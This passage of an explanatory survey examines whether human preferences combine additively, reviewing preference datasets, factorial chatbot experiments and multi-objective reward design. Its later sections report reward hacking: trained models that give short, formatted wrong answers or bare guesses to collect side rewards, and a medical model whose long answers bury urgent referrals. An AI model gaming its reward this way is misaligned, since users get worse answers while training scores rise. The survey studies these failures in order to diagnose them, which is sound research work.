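This person welcomes a tax cut by itself but considers deaths worse when they come with one, because people have then died for money. The interaction contrast is −7 + 5 − 1 + 0 = −3. No rescaling can remove the interaction, because the effect of the tax cut changes direction.

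Most choice models cannot represent such an objection. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, reviewed 277 studies of moral decisions and choice models. In the health studies that used hypothetical choices, the standard model was a weighted sum, sometimes with nonlinear terms. Researchers can divide one weight by another to calculate how much people would pay for a benefit. When some participants refuse to trade and the model gives everyone the same weights, the refusals only raise the average price. The published average may therefore include people who would reject any price.

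Smeele and colleagues found just one exception among the health studies, a 2020 study of policies for relaxing a COVID-19 lockdown, where the trade-offs included higher taxes against fewer deaths. It used the *taboo trade-off aversion* model, which Caspar Chorus and colleagues had proposed in 2018 to allow for trade-offs that people find morally problematic in themselves. The simplest way to do this is to subtract a penalty from any option that accepts a loss of something sacred in return for an ordinary gain. In the table above, with d = 1 for extra deaths and t = 1 for a tax cut, the value is

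v = t − 5d − 3dt.

The last term is the penalty, an ordinary pairwise interaction. A researcher can estimate it like any other, provided the study includes policies with only the deaths and policies with only the tax cut. Even so, a fixed penalty only increases the tax cut needed to offset the deaths. If the value keeps rising with the size of the tax cut, a large enough cut will outweigh both the deaths and the penalty, but someone who believes no amount of money can justify a death would still refuse the trade.

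## What judgements of AI responses show

Most evidence about how people judge AI responses comes from preference datasets, in which people chose between two responses to the same prompt. Nobody varied the features of these responses by design, so researchers have to work out afterwards which features differed and which mattered. Factorial experiments with chatbots avoid that problem, but they may measure trust or persuasion instead of preference.

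### Finding readable features in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, extracted features automatically from seven preference datasets. One holds votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, and another holds upvotes on Reddit comments. Three others, called HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, hold the choices of recruited annotators. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, so the data are poorly suited to testing how accuracy combines with tone. Their method has four steps:

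1. Convert each response to an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to re-express these differences through 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Ask a language model to describe each feature after reading five pairs with high values on it. Keep the description only if it also predicts the feature's values in other pairs.
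4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from a weighted sum of the features.

The features are specific enough for people to understand. On LMArena, responses with headings, lists and bold type won 19 percentage points more often than responses of equal length without them, and responses that refused the request won 31 points less often. The features also resemble the reasons people give. Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, and 60 per cent of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active for that pair of responses, compared with 33 per cent for four inactive features picked at random.

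Movva and colleagues measured prediction by AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random pair that the first response won than to a random pair that it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The weighted sum had an average AUC of 0.672, and a reward model that they fine-tuned on the same choices reached 0.766. By their calculation the sum achieved 67 per cent of the reward model's gain over chance. (Dividing the two average gains, 0.172 by 0.266, gives 65 per cent.)

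### Why the gap does not measure interactions

Part of the other third of the gain reflects detail lost in the sparse features, so not all of it comes from preferences that don't add up. The sum over sparse features kept 84 per cent of the gain from a logistic regression on the full embeddings, which implies an AUC of about 0.705 for that regression. Both models are weighted sums, so about 0.033 of the 0.094 gap comes from compressing 1,536 numbers into a few active features.

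The remaining 0.061 is the AUC gap between a sum over embeddings and a reward model that processes every word. The reward model may do better because it detects things the embedding leaves out, such as factual errors, or because it is better at judging whether a response suits its prompt. The features may also interact in ways a sum leaves out. The two AUC figures can't show how much each of these contributes.

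Replacing the logistic regression with a flexible model of the same 32 features also would not show whether human values add up, because those features describe only the difference between two responses. In the friendliness example, people prefer the friendly version of an accurate answer but the plain version of an inaccurate one. In both pairs, the two responses differ by one unit of friendliness and are equally accurate, so a model given only the difference cannot predict both choices.

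The autoencoder also sets small differences to zero. If response A is slightly more formal than B, and B slightly more formal than C, formality may count only when A is compared with C. One of the kidney-allocation rules in the previous section ignored small differences too. A model like this adds up the contributions of different features, but it may not give each response a single score, so it is not quite an additive value function.

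A better comparison would describe each response separately, fit several models to the same choices, and test them on the same held-out people:

| Model | Input | What an improvement on the row above would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Readable features of each response | |
| Additive model with a part-worth for every level | The same | Curved effects of single features |
| Flexible model, such as decision trees | The same | Interactions between the listed features |
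| Flexible model | The same, plus the kind of request | Effects that depend on the request |
| Reward model | The full text | Missing features and lost detail |

Each model should score the two responses separately and use the Bradley–Terry rule to turn the difference in scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other. Otherwise the flexible model could fit the choices better by letting one response's features change the effect of the other's. The models should also allow for differences between people, since pooled choices can show interactions between features that aren't present in any one person's judgements.

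Chen and colleagues ran part of this comparison on their PRISM ratings. The inputs were measurable text features, such as length, lists and refusal phrases, and which model wrote each response. A logistic model that added up these inputs ranked about 66.1 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. Boosted decision trees, which can represent curves and interactions, did better by 0.76 percentage points (95 per cent interval 0.43 to 1.10).

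To judge the size of that gain, suppose people choose between random pairs of the four answers in the friendliness example, and are so inconsistent that the best possible model predicts 66.9 per cent of their choices, as the trees did. The best additive model would then predict 64.3 per cent, which is 2.6 points lower. The trees' gain was less than a third of that, and some of it may come from curved effects of single features rather than from interactions. Fitting trees that use only one feature each would have shown how much, because a sum of such trees is additive. But the text features are crude, and a model can't find interactions between qualities that its inputs don't measure.

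### Jokes on Reddit

Movva and colleagues also compared the same features across datasets. A language model read up to 10,000 random pairs of responses from each dataset and judged which response in each pair showed a feature more. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. LMArena visitors strongly preferred an informal tone, but PRISM participants disliked it more than any other feature compared.

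This is an interaction between informality and the setting, and no rescaling can remove it, because the effect of informality changes sign from one setting to the other. But the setting is not a feature of the response, so the finding doesn't contradict additivity over response features. Reddit users and PRISM annotators could each have additive values, with a positive part-worth for informality in one group and a negative one in the other. If the estimates are sound, the finding does rule out a single part-worth for informality that holds in every setting.

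There are two reasons for doubt. First, Movva and colleagues held only length constant, so if informal responses on LMArena tend to come from better chatbots, informality could appear to help there even if nobody likes it. Second, the datasets contain different mixes of responses, which can reverse a feature's main effect when features interact within a response. People with the values in the friendliness example would seem to like friendliness in a dataset of mostly accurate answers and dislike it in a dataset of mostly inaccurate ones.

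Comparisons inside one dataset avoid some of these problems. In HH-RLHF, responses that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question won 14 points less often, as did responses that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing. So annotators disliked evasion in general but seem to have wanted it when the request was harmful.

The user's request may also explain an odd result in Community Alignment, where emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. Hostility to environmental concerns is an unlikely reason, since about three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. If irrelevance is the reason, a reward model that learned a fixed penalty for mentioning sustainability would wrongly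 apply it to questions about the environment.

Chen and colleagues found similar shifts in PRISM, where the same people held conversations of different kinds. In conversations about controversial topics, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was worth 1.68 rating points more than in unguided ones. The penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller, and relevance to the prompt was worth 1.43 points less. The kind of request probably changes what people value, because one effect grew and two shrank. If people had only spread their ratings more widely on controversial topics, all three effects would have grown.

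Other results that look like dependence on context may only show that a single feature has a nonlinear effect. PRISM annotators rated responses 8 points lower when they asserted definite opinions and 14 points lower when they declined to express any opinion, but they liked a neutral tone. An additive model can fit this pattern by giving neutrality, the middle level, the highest part-worth.

### Warmth and personal references

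A factorial experiment can directly estimate an interaction between two features of a response. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) assigned each of 407 people in the United Kingdom to one of four versions of an assistant. Participants read that experts had recommended a risk budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. They said whether they would approve it and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. The assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and participants answered both questions again.

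All four versions made the same arguments. The warm versions added greetings, praise and emojis. The contextualized versions explained the arguments through the participant's own occupation, studies or hobbies. This table gives the average fall in confidence in the experts, adjusted for participants' characteristics:

| | No personal references | Personal references |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | 11.75 | 4.16 |
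| **Warm** | 4.04 | 8.15 |

Warmth and personal references each made the assistant less persuasive when used alone, but combining them restored most of the loss. The interaction contrast is 11.69 points (95 per cent interval 2.34 to 21.05). Averaged over the other cue, warmth changed persuasion by −1.86 points and personal references by −1.74. Neither effect is distinguishable from zero, so a reader who saw only these main effects would have concluded that neither cue matters.

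The estimated interaction is a crossover, since half the contrast is larger than either main effect. The crossover is less certain than the interaction. Warmth added 3.99 points when the assistant made personal references, but the interval runs from −2.61 to 10.58. The data are therefore compatible with two cues that always reduce persuasion, strongly when used alone and slightly when combined. Rescaling could remove an interaction of that kind. The study was also slightly too small to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an interaction of the size it found, so the estimate may be too large.

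Differences in length do not explain the result. Personal references added about 21 words whether the assistant was warm or neutral, so the interaction contrast in length was close to zero. The contrast in reading ease was not quite zero, but adjusting for length and readability hardly changed the interaction. Any study of rewritten text needs to check whether the rewriting had side effects like these that differed between conditions.

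The experiment measured a change in belief, not a preference. Yazan and colleagues did not ask which assistant people would rather use, and someone might dislike an assistant that had changed their mind. Between 54 and 60 per cent of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it afterwards, but the interaction between the cues was not detectable in this outcome. Average trust also differed little between the four groups. So the effects of warmth and personal references on belief probably don't add up, but the experiment can't show whether people's evaluations of the responses do.

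### Personality and opinion

*Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2026) came closer to measuring preference. A thousand people in the United Kingdom each spent three to five minutes talking with a version of GPT-5 about a question such as whether the rich should pay more tax. The researchers instructed the assistant to be extroverted or introverted and to argue for or against the proposal. Participants then rated it on five-point scales.

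The effect of the assistant's stance depended on the participant's own opinion, measured beforehand on a scale from −2 (against) to 2 (in favour). The table shows how much a rating changed for each point in favour:

| Rating | Assistant argued for | Assistant argued against |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +0.23 | −0.20 |
| Trust | +0.29 | −0.24 |
| Satisfaction | +0.22 | −0.14 |
| Perceived persuasiveness | +0.27 | −0.25 |

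People rated an assistant more highly if it agreed with them. This is a clear interaction between a feature of the assistant and a feature of the person, so each participant could still have additive values, with a part-worth for stance that depends on their politics. Replacing the feature "argues for the proposal" with "agrees with the user" turns the interaction into a main effect.

The results for personality were weaker, though the effect of the assistant's personality again depended on the person's. Introverts and extroverts gave the extroverted assistant similar ratings, but introverts rated the introverted one as less competent, trustworthy and satisfying than extroverts did.

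Testing additivity over the assistant's features means checking whether its personality changes the effect of its stance. The study's design allows this, but the regressions Eder and colleagues report pair each of the assistant's traits only with the participant's corresponding trait. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of about one point, the standard error of the estimated change in the effect of stance would be about 0.13. The study therefore had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change of about 0.35 points on the five-point scale.

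Satisfaction is the closest rating in the table to a preference, although each person talked to only one assistant and never chose between two. Actual persuasion followed a different pattern from all the ratings. Participants whose assistant agreed with them rated it more persuasive, but those whose assistant disagreed moved further towards its position. Part of that movement may be an artefact, because people with extreme scores on an imprecise questionnaire tend to score closer to the middle when they answer it again. This shift looks like persuasion if the assistant disagreed with them and like resistance if it agreed. It is hard to separate from real persuasion without a group that answered twice but talked to no assistant.

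### Features that help more together

Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, offer a more indirect argument for interactions. They took reward models that read the text of a response and added four measured features, then tested the models on HH-RLHF. The best model gave these results:

| Input | AUC |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.74 |
| Text and length | 0.77 |
| Text and toxicity | 0.80 |
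| Text and refusal indicator | 0.76 |
| Text and similarity to the prompt | 0.79 |
| Text and all four features | 0.84 |

All four features together helped more than any one of them. Oprea and Bâra take this as a sign of interaction effects, but adding up the features' separate effects would produce the same pattern, because each feature adds some information that the others lack. The joint gain is 0.10, less than the 0.16 that the single gains add up to.

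AUC cannot exceed 1, so adding the gains is not quite a fair test either. A better test treats each input as an independent, normally distributed signal. Let d be the distance between the average scores of chosen and rejected responses, in standard deviations. Then AUC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the best weighted sum of independent signals has a d² equal to the sum of theirs. The text alone has a d² of 0.83. The table implies that length adds 0.26, toxicity 0.59, the refusal indicator 0.17 and similarity 0.47. The total is 2.32, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.86. The full model achieved 0.84, slightly less than simple addition predicts, which is unsurprising if the features overlap.

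Their other argument is that features with almost no relation to the choice still improved prediction. For example, the refusal indicator was present in about 72 to 73 per cent of both chosen and rejected responses. An interaction could explain this, as in the friendliness example, where friendliness has no main effect but still matters. But a feature can also make a sum predict better by correcting another input. Suppose the text score rises with length, and people don't care about length. Length would then be unrelated to the choice, but subtracting it from the text score would improve the prediction.

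The full model does contain interaction terms. If h is the model's representation of the text and f the four features, its reward is

r = w·h + φ·f + ψ·(h ⊙ f),

where the last part multiplies text by features. Testing the model again without that part would show whether the products help. Oprea and Bâra report no such version. Even that test would be incomplete, because h may already encode combinations of qualities that a reader would call separate features.

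### What people say they want

People's stated priorities did not predict how much weight they put on the text features that Chen and colleagues chose to represent each quality. But when the researchers scored each response by how strong other participants had found its chatbot on that quality, people who gave a quality a priority one standard deviation higher put 0.85 rating points more weight on it (standard error 0.23). The same analysis gave a figure of 0.00 for the text features. Specific requests also predicted weights, as people who asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight.

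None of this is good evidence for or against additivity. A gap between stated and rewarded priorities might mean that people's weights change from one response to another, but here it seems to come largely from poor measures of the qualities. Even someone with additive values and perfect self-knowledge could show a gap, because a feature's importance depends on how widely it varies. Closing the gap wouldn't establish additivity either, because people can give more weight on average to what they call important and still have values that interact.

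### Separate weights for each user

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether a reward model predicts better when each user has personal weights. Their method writes the reward of user u as

r_u = e · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here, e is a list of 4,096 internal activations that an existing reward model produces for a prompt and response. V converts these into a small number of scores, w̄ is the set of weights that all users share, and δ_u is how much one user's weights differ from the shared ones. Setting every δ_u to zero gives all users the same reward function.

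On Community Alignment, with 200 users and a median of 225 pairs each, the shared weights predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points more accurately than the original reward model. Adding personal weights did not improve accuracy (a change of −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points). Removing the penalty that keeps personal weights small did not change this result, and neither did restricting the test to users with at least 200 pairs. On PRISM, a user's own weights predicted that user's choices no better than those of a randomly chosen other user.

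Eldagla and colleagues checked that the method could find personal differences. They invented 60 users whose tastes often conflicted, and each user's own weights outperformed another user's by 40 percentage points. When they added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method therefore detects strong differences, though it could miss weaker ones. The earlier success of personal reward features came mostly from simulated users, whose differences were also built in.

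People seem to differ in what they prefer. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimated that 18 per cent of annotators preferred paragraphs to lists, although most annotators strongly preferred lists. Giving each annotator a personal weight for that feature raised AUC by up to 1.1 points. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues estimated that the effect of length averaged 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. But estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02, because people had a median of six conversations each. Personal information of any kind improved their predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points. Personal weights can therefore add almost nothing to a model's predictions even when people's tastes vary considerably.

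The failure of personal weights to improve prediction therefore doesn't show that a researcher can ignore differences between people when testing for interactions.

The shared weights also don't show whether values are additive, because a weighted sum of internal activations can still contain an interaction between accuracy and friendliness. To test for one, researchers would need to vary accuracy and friendliness separately across responses, then calculate the interaction contrast in both the model's scores and each person's judgements.

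## What goes wrong when an AI system is trained on the wrong sum

Most of the studies so far tested how well a sum predicts people's judgements of options that someone else had chosen. Training a system on the sum is a harsher test, because the system produces the options itself and searches for the ones that score highest. If the sum overrates some unusual kind of answer, the system tends to find it during training and produce more of it.

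### A sum that predicts well and chooses badly

Suppose an answer has two features. Each point on the first takes 1 unit of effort, each point on the second takes 2, and the system has 10 units to use. People value an answer at the lower of its two scores.

Before training, the system's answers are fairly balanced. The average of the two scores lies anywhere from 1 to 3, and the scores differ by at most 1 point. A researcher who fits a weighted sum to people's ratings of these answers gets

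predicted value = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.25.

If all such answers are equally common, this sum explains 94 per cent of the variance in the ratings. But a system trained to maximise it will put all its effort into the first feature, where a point is cheaper:

| Scores on the two features | Effort | Sum of scores | Predicted value | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 6 | 4 | 1.75 | 2 |
| (3.33, 3.33) | 10 | 6.67 | 3.08 | 3.33 |
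| (5, 2.5) | 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| (10, 0) | 10 | 10 | 4.75 | 0 |

The best answer for people is (3.33, 3.33), but the answer with the highest sum is worthless to them. A system that moved down the rows during training would earn more reward at every step, while people would like its answers more at first and then less. More ratings of ordinary answers would not have revealed the problem, because no ordinary answer has scores so far apart.

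Even a small error in a reward can have a large effect once a system optimises it. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in a state that earns little. If the reward function also gives some credit for a stepping stone on the way, the agent maximises its reward by staying at the stepping stone forever. There it earns on average only a twentieth of the goal's reward per step, which is still more than it would earn by repeatedly going for the goal.

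### Options in a dent

Different weights do not solve the budget problem. With weights w₁ and w₂, a unit of effort adds w₁ to the sum if spent on the first feature and w₂/2 if spent on the second. The system therefore spends everything on the first feature if w₂ is less than twice w₁, and everything on the second if w₂ is more than twice w₁. Both extremes are worth nothing to people. If w₂ is exactly twice w₁, every way of spending the budget gives the same sum, so the balanced answer scores no higher than the extremes.

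The *trade-off frontier* is the set of options that cannot be improved on one feature without getting worse on another. In the budget example, it is a straight line. If each extra point uses more of the budget than the last, the frontier bulges outwards, and maximizing a weighted sum can then give a balanced option even for people whose values do not add up over the features. For example, if scores of x₁ and x₂ use x₁² + x₂² units of a 50-unit budget, maximizing a sum with equal weights gives (5, 5), which is also the best option for people who care only about the lower score.

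The opposite happens when the frontier bends inward. Suppose the only options are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Their weighted totals are 10w₁, 4w₁ + 4w₂ and 10w₂. At least one of the two extremes must score at least their average, 5w₁ + 5w₂, which is more than the balanced option's total for any positive weights. So (4, 4) never has the highest total.

On a graph with one feature on each axis, all the points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. Changing the weights tilts the line, and maximising the total means sliding it outwards until it touches the last available option. The point (4, 4) lies below the straight segment joining the other two, so whatever the weights, at least one of those two has a higher total. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, shows that if the whole frontier curves inwards, a weighted sum can find only its two end points.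 *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning with several objectives, tried other rules for this reason, but notes that most existing methods use weighted sums because they are simple.

This limit applies to linear rules but not to all additive rules. If the part-worth of each score is its square root, (4, 4) totals 4 and each extreme totals 3.16. In the budget example, square roots lead to (6.67, 1.67), which is worth 1.67 to people. This is more than zero but half of what they could have had.

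Average scores can hide answers that some people find worthless. A system that gives answers scoring (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half averages 5 on both features, which looks better than (4, 4). But each person receives only one answer, and every one of those answers is worth nothing to people who judge an answer by its lower score.

### Three causes that look alike

When a system's reward rises and people like its answers less, the aggregation rule is not the only possible cause. Suppose the system in the budget example can also spend effort on a third feature, at 1 unit per point, and the reward is still x₁ + x₂. Training will lead to 10 points on the first feature and none on the others, whichever of these describes people's values:

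| What people value | What is wrong with the reward | Best answer | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + 3x₂ | The weights | (0, 5, 0) | A larger weight on x₂ |
| x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ | A missing feature | (0, 0, 10) | Adding x₃ with enough weight |
| The lower of x₁ and x₂ | The aggregation rule | (3.33, 3.33, 0) | A rule that penalises imbalance |

Training has the same outcome in all three cases, so a developer can't identify the cause from the outcome alone. To find it, the developer has to change the weights, the list of features or the rule while holding the other two fixed.

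A better rule for combining features cannot make up for a missing feature. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) considers a system with limited resources and a reward that omits some attributes people care about. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof covers any continuous reward that increases with each attribute it includes, whether or not the reward is a sum.

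### Equal weights with unequal effects

Fan and colleagues studied the problem of scale by itself. In their ranking tests, the better response is by definition the one that meets more criteria, so an equally weighted count is the right rule and no criterion is missing. Any errors therefore come from the judge's scores.

One problem is that criteria differ in reward gain, which is the difference between the judge's average score for responses that meet a criterion and its average score for responses that don't. When the reward is an average over K criteria, meeting one criterion adds that criterion's gain divided by K to the reward.

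Suppose three criteria have gains of 30, 10 and 10. Response A meets the second and third criteria and gains 20/3 = 6.7 points, while response B meets only the first and gains 30/3 = 10. If every criterion had the average gain of 16.7, A would lead by 5.6 points. The unequal gains shift the difference by 8.9 points in B's favor, so A trails by 3.3.

With Mistral-7B as the judge, the raw scores ranked 99.0 per cent of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response, but 86.4 per cent when it favoured the worse one. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale the scores so that every criterion had the same gain, the rankings got worse. The share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3 to 70.3 per cent, and with another judge and dataset from 37 to 22 per cent. One reason is that dividing by a small gain also magnifies the noise in that criterion's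 scores.

Limiting extreme scores worked better, raising those two figures to 77.2 and 42.1 per cent. Training a model on the raw scores raised its result on a writing benchmark from 43.3 to 45.8, while training it on the limited scores raised it to 52.2. Both rewards were equally weighted sums over the same criteria, so a developer who blamed addition for the poor result from raw scores would have been wrong.

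### Medical rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests the aggregation rule by changing it while keeping the criteria and the training method the same. The starting point is the usual normalised weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts, with negative weights for things to avoid. The alternative sorts the same criteria, word for word, into between two and five groups:

reward = (W₁g₁ + … + W_K g_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K).

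Each g is 1 only if the response satisfies every criterion in the group, and W is the group's total weight. A response can no longer make up for failing one criterion by satisfying others in the same group, but it can still make up for it by satisfying every criterion in another group.

Before any training, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward on a 100-point scale:

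| Edit | Sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Paraphrase, keeping the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Under the sum, a model could apparently gain about 6 points by dropping its most important advice and mentioning one more item. Grouping removes the reward for mentioning items, but it does not penalize dropping the advice much, perhaps because many groups were already failing and one more failure changed nothing. The third row shows that compensation is not the whole problem, since neither reward fell much when the advice was dropped.

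The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on medical questions and evaluated it in two ways. *Coverage* is its score on criteria written for each question, the kind of score the model is trained to increase. *Appropriateness* is its score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 training steps. Answers became almost four times as long. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required not burying the referral in text.

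Changing one part of the reward at a time gave these results:

| Change to the reward | Cause it tests | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the sum) | | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | Rule | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score from the judge | Rule | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| New weights | Weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| One extra criterion | Missing feature | 34.2 | 33.7 |

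Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the rule was part of the cause. The new weights did not help, although they tripled the importance of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised needless tests. This was only one set of weights, so another might have done better. Length was not the main cause either, since a version whose answers were 42 per cent shorter scored only 27.1.

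The extra criterion asked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping did. Some of this gain may be specific to this test, because the new criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. Combining it with groups that the researchers had rewritten, each with a clause stating what would make it fail, raised appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the untrained model. The wrong rule and a missing feature therefore each seem to explain part of the damage, but some remains unexplained.

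The measured damage also depends on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8, though that judge also rated the grouped version above the sum. On a separate measure of appropriateness, training on a sum lowered scores by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised them by 16 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria word for word recovered at most 3 points.

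Two other results suggest that the danger comes from how hard a system optimises the sum. A strong penalty for moving away from the untrained model kept appropriateness at 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. The researchers also trained the model to imitate published responses, each chosen from six for having the highest rubric score, and appropriateness rose to 66.3. Picking the best of six optimises the score far less than training against the rubric for 300 steps, though the improvement may also reflect the quality of the models that wrote those responses.

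### When the easiest reward wins

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a language model learning mathematics earned equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and a suitable length. As the model learned to give short, correctly formatted wrong answers, its average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 between steps 35 and 40 of training, while its accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

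Yuan and colleagues point out that a correct answer with no other merit and a wrong answer in the right format earn the same total. They changed the weights during training, raising them for rewards that were low, unstable or no longer improving. The averages over three sets of mathematics problems were:

| Model | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
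| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The second model is the best by the standard of the equally weighted sum. Training optimized the reward, but the reward gave too little weight to accuracy. The remedy still used a weighted sum at every step, so this experiment suggests that the weights were the problem, although changing them during training also affects what the model learns first.

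### The search agent

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a case that is harder to diagnose. Verma trained an agent to answer factual questions by searching a collection of documents. The reward was a weighted sum of five parts: credit for overlap with the correct answer, credit for basing the answer on retrieved text, and penalties for using tools, repeating searches and making malformed requests. A wrong answer could still earn the credit for using retrieved text and avoid all three penalties.

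By step 1,000 the training score had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions on which the agent's answer exactly matched the correct one had fallen to 19.9 per cent, from about 26.8 per cent at step 500. About 88 per cent of answers had support in the retrieved text. Training broke down at step 1,302, when answers became too long. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training broke down again at step 1,416.

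Verma blames the structure of the reward and argues that new weights would only move the problem, because wrong answers could still earn the side rewards. They could, but with small enough weights those rewards might not be worth pursuing at the expense of accuracy. Verma reports no run with the same sum and different weights, so we can't tell from this case whether the fault lay in adding the rewards or in the weights. In a later run, an ungated sum did worse than Verma's final reward but did not collapse, which suggests that adding the parts was not enough by itself to cause the breakdown.

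There is also reason to be cautious about the numbers. Verma describes an agent that searched a lot to look diligent, but at step 1,000 it made only about one search per question. The figures fit better with an agent that loses reward for every search and can raise its reward by searching less. Two evaluations of a later model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent. This gap is unexplained, and it is larger than the fall in accuracy that Verma attributes to the reward.

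### When training misses the sum's own best answer

A system can also end up with answers that score badly even on the reward it was trained on. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured how often at least one of four attempts was correct:

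| Reward | At least one of four correct | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Under the equal sum, the model learned to guess. A nine-token guess always earned the brevity point and was correct about a fifth of the time, so it averaged 1.2 points, while a long solution could earn at most 1. Li and colleagues also prove a general version of this result in a simple model of training. Suppose one behaviour always earns the brevity point, another earns the correctness point 90 per cent of the time, and neither earns both. Training on an equal sum always ends with the first behaviour, even if the system starts by strongly favouring the second.

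Changing the weights could correct the sum, but in practice it did not reliably prevent the failure. If people care nine times as much about correctness, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the second behaviour 0.81 and the first only 0.1. In another experiment, the second reward was for giving a negative number as the answer, although a negative answer was correct for only about 5 per cent of problems. A smaller model trained with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gave negative answers almost every time and was right at most 3 per cent of the time, so its average reward was about 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.13. The same model trained only on correctness was right 31 per cent of the time, which would have given it an average reward of at least 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28 under the same weighted sum.

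Here the weighted sum ranked the two trained models correctly, but training on it produced the worse one. The training method, *group relative policy optimization*, samples several answers to the same problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and one is negative, that answer's reward is 2.65 standard deviations above the average whether the weight on negative answers is 0.1 or 1. A small weight therefore has the same effect as a large one on the hardest problems. The larger model did not fail this way with the same weights, so the outcome is hard to predict.

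The rule that takes the lower of the two rewards failed in a similar way. It rewards only answers that are both correct and short, which is sensible for people who insist on both. The model trained on it guessed, and earned the reward about 21 per cent of the time. The model trained with brevity counted only for correct answers gave short, correct answers 33 per cent of the time, so the first model could have earned its own reward much more often.

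Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, compared adding rewards for accuracy and format with multiplying them. They tested three models on two sets of science questions. The goal was an answer that is both correct and properly formatted. Multiplying the rewards fits that goal more closely, but it produced more such answers than adding them in only three of the six comparisons.

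## What to use when a simple sum fails

When a test shows that values do not add up, the best replacement for the sum depends on the pattern in the data. For each common pattern, the table gives an *aggregation rule*, a formula that turns scores on separate features into one number.

| Pattern in the data | Rule | Formula | What six yes-or-no features need |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interactions | Weighted sum | w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ | 6 weights |
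| Curved effects of single features | Additive with free shapes | v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) | 6 weights, since two levels cannot make a curve |
| Removable interactions | Rescaled total | F(v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ)) | 6 weights and the shape of F |
| A few stable interactions | Pairwise terms | weighted sum + w₁₂x₁x₂ + … | 6 weights and up to 15 more |
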